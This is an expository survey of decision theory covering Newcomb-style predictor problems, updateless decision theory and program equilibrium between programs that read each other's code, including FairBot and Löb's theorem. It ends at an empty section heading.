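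Yudkowsky objects that Rachel wishes only to be someone who takes box B, whatever genes, beliefs or method of reasoning would come with that. In the gum case she would be wishing for a different gene, which no choice of hers could give her. But Rachel can answer that the contents of box B are also beyond her control by the time she chooses. She judges an action by what it adds to the situation she is in, whereas Yudkowsky judges a way of deciding by its results wherever agents use it. Rachel and Irene already agree about the winnings, so comparing winnings alone can't settle which standard is right.

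Gibbard and Harper test the appeal to winnings on a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the subject sees what is in box B before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find the million dollars, and only 100 of those also take the $1,000. The other 9,900 belong to a group that tends to get rich, but each of them refuses money they can see when the million is already secure. The appeal to winnings would favor this refusal, which Gibbard and Harper consider absurd, so they conclude that the argument must be flawed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes the same view of a transparent version of the problem. He says that most people who rationally take both boxes leave with $1,000, while almost all who irrationally take one leave with a million.

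Yudkowsky and Soares respond that refusing the visible $1,000 has the same structure as paying the driver. In both cases, the agent gives up $1,000 after receiving a benefit worth $1,000,000, and it received that benefit only because somebody predicted that it would give up the $1,000. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay but that the subject should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because of how they are described, since a broken promise has moral overtones and an untouched box doesn't. The shared structure is a good reason to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't settle which intuition to give up. A consistent two-boxer can say that a hitchhiker who cares only about money shouldn't pay.

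Yudkowsky claims that a causal agent that cares only about outcomes and expects to meet such predictors would want to replace its own algorithm. Rachel could accept this too, since rewriting herself before the prediction would cause the Predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have shown that causal decision theory is irrational.

Neither side has an exact definition of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They also give an example that shows why this is hard to state precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an agent, and punishes any agent that takes the same action as the copy. The rule is stated only in terms of actions, but Fiona is always punished and other agents may not be.

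### Agent Simulates Predictor

So far the Predictor has been equally reliable about every algorithm. In April 2010, Gary Drescher posted a problem to a decision theory mailing list in which the Predictor's reliability varies between algorithms. It became known as Agent Simulates Predictor. *Example decision theory problem*, a 2011 online discussion, presents it as a case in which agents with more computing power can do worse than agents with less.

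Drescher's Predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent in detail, but it understands in general terms how the agent makes decisions. The agent can simulate the Predictor completely, and by doing so it finds out whether box B is full. It then treats the contents as settled, which makes taking both boxes better by $1,000. The Predictor can follow this reasoning in outline, so it expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000. An agent that couldn't run the simulation might have taken only box B and found a million dollars in it.

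*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with programs that search for mathematical proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The Predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and leaves box B empty if it finds none. One of the two programs can search without limit but has only the standard axioms of arithmetic. The other can search only for proofs up to a fixed length but has the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that whatever the arithmetic axioms prove is true.

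An agent with the limited search and the stronger axioms can prove that it will take only box B exactly when the Predictor finds a proof that it will. Taking only box B therefore leads to $1,000,000, and the agent finds no proof of anything better, so it does that and gets the money. If the roles are reversed, the agent has the unlimited search and the weaker axioms, and it can work out by brute force whether box B is full. Whether the box is full or empty, the agent proves that taking both boxes gives it more, so it takes both. The Predictor proves this in advance and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. The two agents also have different axioms, so computing power isn't the only possible reason the first gets more.

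In both of these models the Predictor is right, and the agent that does badly takes both boxes. To see whether the algorithm matters separately from the choice, we need two agents that both take only box B. Suppose the Predictor runs a copy of the agent's program for up to a million steps and leaves box B empty if the program hasn't answered by then. One agent, "Fixed-rule", returns "box B" at its first step. The other, "Long-search", examines a billion arguments about the problem and returns the choice that the best one supports, which turns out to be box B.

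| Program | Steps | Choice | Prediction | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule | 1 | Box B | Box B | $1,000,000 |
| Long-search | 1 billion | Box B | None | $0 |
| A rule to take both boxes | 1 | Both | Both | $1,000 |

Long-search earns a million dollars less than fixed-rule, though both give the same output. It even does worse than a program that takes both boxes. This is because the Predictor has to make its prediction before the search finishes. Long-search pays no fee for computing and has no deadline for choosing.

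The payoffs also depend on what the Predictor does when it can't make a prediction. One contributor to *Example decision theory problem* complained that the original left this out. If this Predictor filled the box by default, long-search would earn as much as fixed-rule.

This Predictor makes the problem algorithm-determined, since the mechanism has to refer to the length of the agent's calculation. Unlike in the alphabetical problem, the Predictor doesn't favor any method of reasoning. It only tries to find out what the agent will choose, which is easier with some algorithms than with others. Yudkowsky's case for the fairness of Newcomb's problem relied both on the Predictor's indifference to algorithms and on equal payoffs for equal choices. Only the first condition holds here, because agents who make the same choice can receive different payoffs.

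Another contributor to *Example decision theory problem* argues that the problem is ill-posed because outcomes should depend only on an agent's strategy, which is its decision function. The Predictor is part of the world, so it would be allowed to simulate the strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. This rule would keep every problem decision-determined, but only by definition. A real predictor with a copy of an agent's code has to work out the strategy from the code, and it may run out of time.

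Gloria's method also needs a change, because it begins with one payoff for each decision-type, and here the type that takes box B has two. She could assign payoffs to combinations of a choice and a running time. "Box B within a million steps" would then be worth $1,000,000, and "box B after a million steps" would be worth nothing. She would have to finish this comparison within a million steps herself, which is easy with two boxes but might not be in a larger problem.

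Even with running time included, a decision function doesn't always determine the payoff. Suppose a third program, "long-count", counts to a billion and then returns "box B". A Predictor that only runs programs would give up on it, as it does on long-search. But a Predictor that reads the code could see at once that the counting doesn't affect the answer, and it would fill the box. Reading the code of long-search wouldn't help, because its answer depends on the result of the search. If the two programs return the same answer after the same number of steps, their decision functions are identical even with timing included, but the Predictor that reads code pays only long-count.

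## Designing an agent to act for you: a written policy or a program that chooses

Newcomb's problem is about what an existing agent should choose. In a series of online posts in 2009, AI safety researcher Anna Salamon started with how to design the agent. In her example, a designer wants to build an agent called Joe to win things on her behalf. She could give him a written policy that covers every situation in advance, or a program that works out what to do in each situation as he encounters it.

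### Algorithms that compare alternatives

Salamon defines a could/would/should algorithm as any algorithm that considers a list of alternatives, estimates the payoff it would get from each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. To specify one, the designer needs a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ (what the agent "could" do) and a number U(aᵢ) for each (what it "would" get). The look-ahead vacuum cleaner fits this definition.

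A system can have specific and useful effects without considering alternatives. A river carves a valley and a thermostat keeps a room warm, but neither contains a list of other things it might do, with an estimate for each.

Considering alternatives doesn't guarantee success either. The definition allows any list of actions and any scores, so a cleaner that scored its actions by rolling dice would qualify. Salamon therefore asks why such algorithms are useful. People, some animals, and programs for playing games or scheduling work all roughly fit the definition, which she takes as a sign that the algorithms are useful. This evidence is fairly weak. One commenter pointed out that if the animals inherited the trait from a single ancestor and programmers copied it from themselves, it may have arisen only once. Another objected that people mostly choose by rules of thumb and make up the comparison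 afterwards.

Salamon thinks there is a difficulty with the seemingly obvious explanation that an agent does better if it can compare its options. A deterministic agent carries out only one sequence of movements. Look-ahead always goes right from a clean A, so asking what would happen if it went left means asking about something impossible. A commenter replied that we should distinguish an action's payoff from a model's estimate of that payoff. Look-ahead can calculate an estimate for Left without ever moving left.

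This reply is correct, but it doesn't specify which facts the model should hold fixed. In chess, it's enough to hold fixed the rules and the assumption that the opponent will reply with the best available move. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent holds the contents of box B fixed and Gloria doesn't. Salamon thinks the whole dispute about the problem is over which "woulds" an agent should use.

### Putting the designer's reasoning inside Joe

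If the designer knows nothing about Joe's world, she has no reason to make him a chooser. The best Joe might be a bundle of wires that happens to have good physical effects. Salamon therefore assumes that Joe's actions can affect the world, and so can his policy, which includes what he would have done on other inputs, but that his internal wiring makes no further difference. She calls this the policy-equivalence assumption. In Yudkowsky's terms, it makes the designer's problem decision-determined.

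Under this assumption, two Joes with the same policy bring the designer the same winnings, so she can put any computation inside him that keeps the policy the same. If she can work out what Joe should do, she can build a device that goes through the same reasoning, install it in Joe, and connect its output to his motors, so that he does what she would have chosen for him.

Joe also inherits the designer's "woulds". Suppose she builds him before the Predictor fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem. Even a causal designer will then want a Joe who takes only box B, just as a causal agent would bind itself in advance to taking only that box. When Joe runs the same reasoning, "if I take only box B" means "if my designer had built a Joe who takes only box B". He therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, although his action can no longer change what is in box B.

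The result depends on when she builds him and which decision theory she uses. If the Predictor had filled the boxes before she started work, a causal designer would treat the contents as settled and build a Joe who takes both boxes. Salamon accepts that designers with different decision theories will build different agents, but considers this regress harmless because we can still learn something by asking which agents each theory leads designers to build.

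### When a written policy is enough

The designer loses nothing by installing her reasoning in Joe, but she doesn't necessarily gain anything. With unlimited computing, she could work out the best policy beforehand and write it into Joe as a table, and he would win just as much. Salamon concludes that a Joe who chooses for himself is better only if computing is limited. In her chess example, Joe knows which move he has to answer, so he can spend all his computing on that position, while a designer who writes his policy in advance has to prepare for moves the opponent will never make.

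Suppose Joe has to answer five moves, the opponent has 30 options each time, and working out one answer takes a second. A complete policy has to cover 30 + 30² + 30³ + 30⁴ + 30⁵ = 25,137,930 sequences of opposing moves, which would take the designer about 291 days. Joe needs only five seconds, because he works out only the five answers he gives.

A written policy suits a thermostat, which needs only one instruction for a cold room and another for a warm one. A programmer who commented on Salamon's posts couldn't recall ever writing code that collected possible actions, scored them and took the best. He divided the situations into cases himself and wrote down the right action for each. He thought a programmer could leave out the comparison of alternatives only if he could list the cases ahead of time.

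Another commenter, Silas Barta, imagined a chess program that chose its move directly from the position of the pieces, without examining alternatives. He argued that the program could play well only if some earlier process had explored the game and found regularities it could use. Like Yudkowsky's table of products, such a program takes less work to use because somebody or something did the work earlier.

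Limited computing also makes the policy-equivalence assumption harder to defend. If Joe can run out of time, it matters which program he runs, because a slow one may fail to move. One commenter objected that running time is just one more way an algorithm affects the outcome, so ignoring all the others doesn't simplify the problem much. The designer can answer part of this objection by including the time of each action in the policy, as Russell and Subramanian do, but the machine still limits which policies she can choose from.

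### When the heat of computing matters

Heat, like timing, is a by-product of computation, and it is the exception Salamon gives. If the heat from Joe's computing has effects as important as those of his chosen actions, the designer may do better with an agent that doesn't compare alternatives.

Suppose Joe sits inside a small sealed cold store and controls its vents. One version of him follows a timer and gives off 1 watt of heat. Another predicts the weather, compares ways of setting the vents, and gives off 50 watts. Even if both open and close the vents at the same moments, the second may melt the contents. The two versions have the same policy, even when it includes timing, but the designer should prefer the timer.

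For most present-day agents, a small amount of heat hardly matters compared with what they do. Salamon suggests that this could change in the distant future if machines compute close to the limits of physical efficiency, since a computation's side effects might then be larger relative to its output. More generally, her argument fails whenever the choice of agent has important effects that don't go through the agent's policy. One example that doesn't involve heat is a Predictor that reads code and pays long-count but not long-search.

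### Can we tell which systems consider alternatives?

Salamon's readers disagreed about whether her category has a clear boundary. One reader defined an agent as an algorithm that evaluates several possible outputs for a given input and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. On this view, we have to look inside a system to decide whether it is an agent. A planet isn't one, because it does no computation that we could interpret as comparing choices.

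Barta wasn't convinced. He asked why a planet shouldn't count as having alternatives and a preference among them, since the laws of physics imply where it could go if other bodies had different positions and masses, and it always takes the path that the laws select. Nesov replied that we can describe the same path as the maximum of many different functions under different constraints, and nothing singles out one of them as what the planet wants. For example, its orbit would look the same if it wanted to be a whale but couldn't become one.

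But Nesov also doubted that anyone could say precisely what counts as an agent. He imagined a person in 3000 BC who has just died and can never affect the world again. From the outside, this person behaves no differently from a tree, so the difference must lie in the internal structure. We might say that the person would act on preferences again after a recovery, but we can also imagine changes that would turn a tree into something with preferences. Nesov said he didn't know how to make precise the judgement that people run the right kind of computation and trees don't, though he didn't exactly deny it.

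A third commenter proposed testing whether a system considers alternatives by asking if we could, in principle, observe physical representations of them inside it and the values it assigns to them. A chess computer passes this test, while a pebble fails because its alternatives exist only in the mind of whoever is modelling it. The test also separates look-ahead, which has to store three scores, from dirt-first, which stores none. Barta answered that someone would still have to specify which observations count as evidence of a representation.

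How much precision we need depends on the purpose. Nesov wanted a theory for finding the preferences of any system, including a human, and an informal judgement isn't good enough for that. Joe's designer only has to choose between programs she can read, so her argument holds even if some systems are impossible to classify.

### Updateless decision theory

Salamon describes Joe's way of choosing as "act according to the policy my creator would have chosen". She identifies it with updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai developed. Under most theories, an agent updates on what it observes by ruling out the possibilities that the observation contradicts, then chooses the best action for those that remain. An updateless agent evaluates its policy using the probabilities it had at the start, and uses the observation only to find out which part of the policy applies.

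Nesov's "counterfactual mugging" shows the difference. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails. An agent that updates compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses. An updateless agent compares the two policies:

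Pay after tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse after tails: $0

The agent therefore pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* gives the intuition as "You're all your copies at once", meaning that the agent decides for both the copy that sees heads and the copy that sees tails.

A designer who builds Joe before the toss has an ordinary reason to make him pay, since she expects to gain $4,950. Joe's own reason to pay is less clear once he knows that the coin landed tails. He might care about what would have happened after heads, although he knows the coin didn't land that way. One participant in the online discussion suggested instead that the agent cares only about taking the action that its built-in formula ranks highest. On that interpretation, Joe does his duty and doesn't mind losing the $100.

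Dai's first version of the theory, UDT1, chooses one output at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it formally. When the algorithm receives an input X, it gives each possible output Y the score

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest score. Here E is a complete account of how every possible world might run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the worlds would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls M the algorithm's "mathematical intuition", and the theory doesn't include a method for computing it.

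### Two copies that must answer differently

Salamon extends her argument to a designer whose choice applies to a whole group of agents running the same algorithm. She leaves aside agents that receive each other's policies as inputs, which raise a separate problem. Dai found a simple example showing that choosing one output at a time can go wrong in a group running the same algorithm.

Two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms. One is told "1" and the other "2", and each has to answer A or B. If their answers differ, each gets $10. If they are the same, neither gets anything. Both copies want the total to be as large as possible. There are four mappings from inputs to answers:

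| Mapping | Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $20 |
| BA | B | A | $20 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

Suppose both copies run UDT1. If the copy told "1" thinks the other is equally likely to answer A or B, each of its own answers scores $10. If it thinks the other will answer as it does, each scores $0. Its two answers tie either way. The copy told "2" faces the same tie, and if both break it by choosing the answer that comes first alphabetically, both answer A and get nothing.

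A defender of UDT1 pointed out that the right M would solve the problem. If the first copy is certain that the other will answer B, it scores A at $20 and B at $0, so it answers A. If the second is certain that the other will answer A, it answers B. A critic called this cheating, because the defender had chosen the answers first and then built them into M. The defender replied that the aim was only to prove that some UDT1 agent succeeds. That is true, but whoever supplies this M has already coordinated the two copies' answers.

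Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses a whole mapping. As McAllister describes it, the algorithm sets its input aside and scores every mapping f:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

It then picks the mapping with the highest score, f*, and returns f*(X), that mapping's answer for the input X. In Dai's example, it rejects AA and BB, which score $0.

The repair also helps when no options are tied. *UDT1.01*, a later review of the theory, treats copies in different situations as players with the same payoffs in a game. Such a game can have an equilibrium that isn't the best outcome. For example, suppose each copy gets $10 if both answer B, $1 if both answer A, and nothing if their answers differ. If each copy expects the other to answer A, neither can do better by answering B, so they get $2 in total. An algorithm that compares whole mappings picks the one in which both answer B, for a total of $20.

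### Who breaks the tie?

In Dai's original example, AB and BA both score $20. McAllister refers to "the" mapping with the highest score and gives no rule for ties. The copies need such a rule because each searches separately. If the copy told "1" picks AB and the copy told "2" picks BA, both answer A and the total is $0, even though each picked one of the best mappings.

One rule that works is to go through the mappings in the order AA, AB, BA, BB and take the first with the highest score. Both copies then choose AB, so one answers A and the other answers B. Taking the last works equally well if both copies do it, since they then choose BA. But if one copy takes the first and the other takes the last, they give the same answer and get nothing. If each tosses a coin to choose between AB and BA, they choose the same mapping half the time and get $10 on average.

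Running the same program isn't enough if the rule can depend on the input. A program might search from the top of the list when given "1" and from the bottom when given "2", in which case both copies would answer A.

The tie-breaking rule is part of the algorithm. The payoff table doesn't determine the rule, since AB and BA are equally good. We can't infer it from the mapping a copy selects either, since a program that goes through the list backwards and takes the last of the best mappings it finds also selects AB. Two copies with different rules can therefore succeed if their rules happen to select the same mapping. They are guaranteed to select the same mapping if they use the same rule and it doesn't depend on the input or on chance.

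An early wording of the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* equates the "best algorithm" with the best mapping from observations to actions, which leaves out this point. Here there are two best mappings, and a copy also needs a way to choose the one its partner will use.

A designer can avoid the difficulty by breaking the tie herself and writing AB into both copies. If she wants the copies to choose for themselves, she has to give them the same way of breaking ties as well as the same goal.

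UDT1.1 also brings back the computation that Joe's program was supposed to avoid. Joe could work on just the position in front of him, which was his advantage over a written policy, but UDT1.1 compares complete policies before it looks at its input. McAllister notes that an algorithm that remembers f* needs no further calculations of expected utility. Once Joe has stored f*, he only looks up his answers, as he would if the designer had written the policy for him.

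The search is far too long for most problems. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 histories to plan for, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ policies. Joe will meet only ten of those histories in any one run. According to another version of the entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent should behave as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to consider everything explicitly beforehand. An agent using UDT1.1 behaves as if it had made those commitments, but it has to consider every policy beforehand to do so.

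No shortcut works for every environment. *UDT1.01* points out that, for any policy, we can imagine an environment that rewards an agent with exactly that policy and punishes all others, so a search that skips a policy may miss the only one that is rewarded. A designer who wants Joe to find a good policy in a reasonable time therefore has to make some assumptions about the environments Joe will meet.

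## Programs that read each other's code

Salamon set aside agents that receive each other's policies as inputs because of a difficulty with counting them. Suppose two players face the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player's policy can be any function from the other player's policies to an action, either "cooperate" or "defect". Each player must then have more policies than the other, which is impossible. The proof takes three lines:

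1. Let Player 1 have m policies and Player 2 have n.
2. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign one of two actions to each of n policies, so m = 2ⁿ, and by the same reasoning n = 2ᵐ.
3. But 2ⁿ is greater than n for every n, so m is greater than n and n is greater than m.

For example, if Player 2 starts with only "always cooperate" and "always defect", Player 1 has four functions of those two policies. Player 2 then needs 2⁴ = 16 functions of those four, and Player 1 needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions of those 16. This continues without end, so neither list is ever complete.

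An infinite set of policies can't contain every function from policies to actions either. Suppose both players choose from the same infinite set, in which every policy p has an action p(q) against every policy q. Let d be the function that assigns to each p the opposite of p(p). For every p in the set, d and p act differently against p, so d isn't in the set. The same construction produced the function that no program computes.

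Programs avoid the difficulty because they are finite texts. One program can take another's text as input, and the players choose from the list of possible programs instead of from all functions. Most functions from programs to actions have no program that computes them, so neither player needs more options than the other.

We can still try to write d as a program. It would run the other program on that program's own text and return the opposite action. Against "always cooperate" it defects. But if its input is its own text, it has to run itself on that same text, which repeats forever, so it never returns an action. So there is no contradiction, but anyone who designs a game between programs has to decide what happens when a program doesn't halt.

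### Program equilibrium

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) avoids that problem by allowing only programs without loops. Each player submits a program in an agreed language, and a computer runs both programs, each with access to the text of both. The game relies on John von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each wants the other's space open and their own closed, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

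Consider this program, which we can call the text-matcher:

```
if the other program's text equals this program's text, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If Player 2 submits anything else, Player 1's program defects and Player 2 gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs while the other does not, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

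The action of Player 1's program depends on which program Player 2 submits, so the usual argument for defecting, which compares the two actions while holding the other player's action fixed, doesn't work here. A program that always defects has a different text from the text-matcher, so the text-matcher defects against it and it gets 1, not 5.

In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast episode about program equilibrium, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld says that researchers invented this game in about 1984 and reinvented it roughly three times. The early papers all found the same program. As a possible use, he suggests that a charity that relies on an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities could publish the system's source code, and the others could condition their own giving on it. They would need some assurance that the charity runs the published code.

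Tennenholtz proves more generally that, in games with any number of players, programs can sustain any payoffs the players could get by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as everyone gets at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent defects can still get 1 by defecting. The program compares the players' texts as before, carries out the agreed strategies if the texts are the same, and otherwise punishes whoever deviated.

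The agreed strategies need not be fair. Suppose Player 1's program always cooperates and Player 2's cooperates half the time. Player 1 gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 on average, and Player 2 gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. Both get more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so a pair of text-matching programs can sustain this outcome too. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than defect. Access to code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to choose among equilibria.

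### Renaming one variable

Suppose both players write the text-matcher, but Player 1 stores the other program's text in a variable called "other" and Player 2 calls that variable "opponent". The two programs carry out the same steps, but their texts differ, so both defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3.

Whether the renaming changes the mapping depends on what we count as the input. In Tennenholtz's game, the computer supplies both texts, and both versions cooperate if the texts are equal and defect otherwise. The versions are therefore extensionally equivalent if the input is the pair of texts. If the input is only the opponent's text, their mappings differ, because each version cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Filan points this out about a similar pair of programs.

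A third version avoids this ambiguity. It uses the name "opponent" but contains a quoted copy of Player 1's program, and it cooperates only if the other program's text equals that copy. We can call it "fixed-target". Each row of the table shows what one version does against the others:

| | Against original | Against renamed | Against fixed-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
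| **Renamed** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Fixed-target** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

Original and fixed-target map opponents to actions in the same way, since both cooperate only with original. But a player who submits original against original gets 3, while one who submits fixed-target against original gets 0, because fixed-target cooperates and original defects. The game is therefore algorithm-determined. The payoffs also depend on which program implements the algorithm, since original and renamed implement the same algorithm but fail to cooperate with each other.

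Other trivial changes have the same effect. Oesterheld mentions an extra space, and a version that tests whether the texts differ instead of whether they are equal. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the examples of an added comment and a copy in another programming language. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text, but matching texts is much harder if they write long programs independently.

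A looser test of the text tolerates small differences but is easier to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in about 2014 in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a program that uses the text only to find out what the opponent will do. They call it FairBot:

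```
if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

The proofs start from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole-number arithmetic, which are strong enough to describe programs and their outputs. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof that the program will cooperate is very short. If the axioms are sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because no proof exists that such a program will cooperate.

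Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, so each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Critch put a version of this question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

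The reason is Löb's theorem: if the axioms prove □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true"), they also prove P. Here □P means "there is a proof of P". The theorem is surprising because □P → P seems harmless for any P. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers. If the axioms proved "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true", they would also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

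Vladimir Slepnev, in an unpublished draft, was the first to apply the theorem to FairBot. Barasz and colleagues give the argument for two separately written versions, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The axioms prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. This follows from the code, since each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
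2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot's condition is met, and both do cooperate.

Most of the work happens in the last line, so it is worth seeing why Löb's theorem holds. Let P be "A and B". Logicians can construct a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → P, or roughly "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". The argument then goes as follows:

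1. Suppose S has a proof. Then □S → P has one too, because it is equivalent to S.
2. □S also has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that the axioms can describe. Together with □S → P, it gives a proof of P. So □S → □P.
3. Line 4 of the FairBot argument is □P → P. Combining it with the previous step gives □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so we have now proved S.
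5. Since S has a proof, □S is provable, and □S → P then gives P.

Neither program has to go first, because the proof is about both of them at once.

The result depends on which action requires a proof. Suppose each program defects if there is a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, even though they look friendlier than FairBot because they cooperate by default. The proof is the same five lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

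### What FairBot ignores, and what it misses

FairBot still cooperates after changes to variable names, programming languages and, within limits, axioms. Some programs, including FairBot but not the text-matcher, choose their actions based only on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues prove that these programs treat two opponents identically if the axioms prove that the two opponents act identically against every program.

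However, other programs can still respond to FairBot's exact text. Barasz and colleagues also describe JustBot, which contains a quoted copy of FairBot and cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same test, so the two have the same decision function. But someone could write an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text. FairBot and JustBot would both cooperate with this opponent, but it would defect against JustBot, so FairBot would get 3 and JustBot would get 0. The game is therefore still algorithm-determined if opponents can respond to a program's text.

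FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests, so FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other, as do two PrudentBots.

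The second proof may use an extra axiom, which states that the Peano axioms are consistent. The proof needs this axiom because FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only if there is no proof that the defector cooperates. If the Peano axioms were inconsistent, they would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates. If they are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency.

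No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, somebody could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described can't be implemented, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if no proof exists, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch replaces FairBot with FairBot_k, which looks only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none.

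If k is very small, two copies of FairBot_k find no proof and defect. The outcome for large k is less clear, because the original version of Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length. The proof that both cooperate might always be slightly too long for the search.

Critch proves a version of the theorem for limited proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₘP for "P has a proof of at most m characters". If the axioms prove that

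□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

and f(k) grows fast enough, then there is a threshold above which p(k) is true for every k, and the axioms prove this too. To apply the theorem to FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) = k. The condition holds because of FairBot_k's code: if there is a proof of at most k characters that the other copy cooperates, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. So two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

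The limit f(k) has to grow faster than roughly the logarithm of k, because a proof about FairBot_k has to mention k, and writing a number takes only about as many digits as its logarithm. Doubling k doubles the length of the proofs the program can search, but it adds only one binary digit to the number. At some point the proof fits within the limit. (The exact condition also allows for the extra length needed to prove that a proof exists, which Critch expects to be modest in practical systems.)

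The programs can cooperate even if they aren't copies of each other. Critch calls a program "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever a short enough proof shows that its opponent will cooperate. The function G determines how much the allowed proof length increases with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once their proof-length limits are large enough.

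The theorem guarantees a threshold but doesn't make the search practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, so a program can't try them all. Barasz and colleagues accept that the computations might be intractably long, and say their results show that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

A causal designer would have an ordinary reason to submit a FairBot, because the opponent's program reads whatever the designer submits. It is less obvious why the program itself should cooperate. Critch imagines two FairBots that print their answers at the same moment in separate rooms, so neither printout causes the other. He argues that it is still logically impossible for one of them to gain by printing "defect" at the last moment, because a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

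### Running the opponent

A program could also find out what its opponent does by running it. The simplest program of this kind runs its opponent, with its own text as the input, and makes the same move the opponent makes. This works against a program that always cooperates or always defects, but if two programs that simulate their opponents this way meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever acts.

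Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by giving the program a small probability, ε, of cooperating without running anything:

```
with probability ε, cooperate
otherwise, run the other program against this one and return its action
```

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Player 1's program has a 90% chance of running Player 2's, which has a 90% chance of running Player 1's again, and so on. If the chain stops at the third program, that program cooperates, the second copies it, and the first copies the second. The first program also cooperates if the chain stops anywhere else. The chain contains ten programs on average and more than 50 about 0.5% of the time. The probability that it never ends is zero.

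Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with levels of simulation in place of the rounds of a repeated game, although the players act only once.

Against an unconditional defector, the program cooperates with probability ε. The defector therefore gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on average, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. FairBot would never cooperate with such an opponent, so simulation does slightly worse here than proof.

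If the probability ε is too high, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) puts the limit at 2/3 for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4. If a lone defector gets 5, as in the table used here, the limit falls to 1/3. With ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent that cooperates with probability 5/6 gets about 3.02 on average, slightly more than it would by always cooperating.

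### Text, proof and observation

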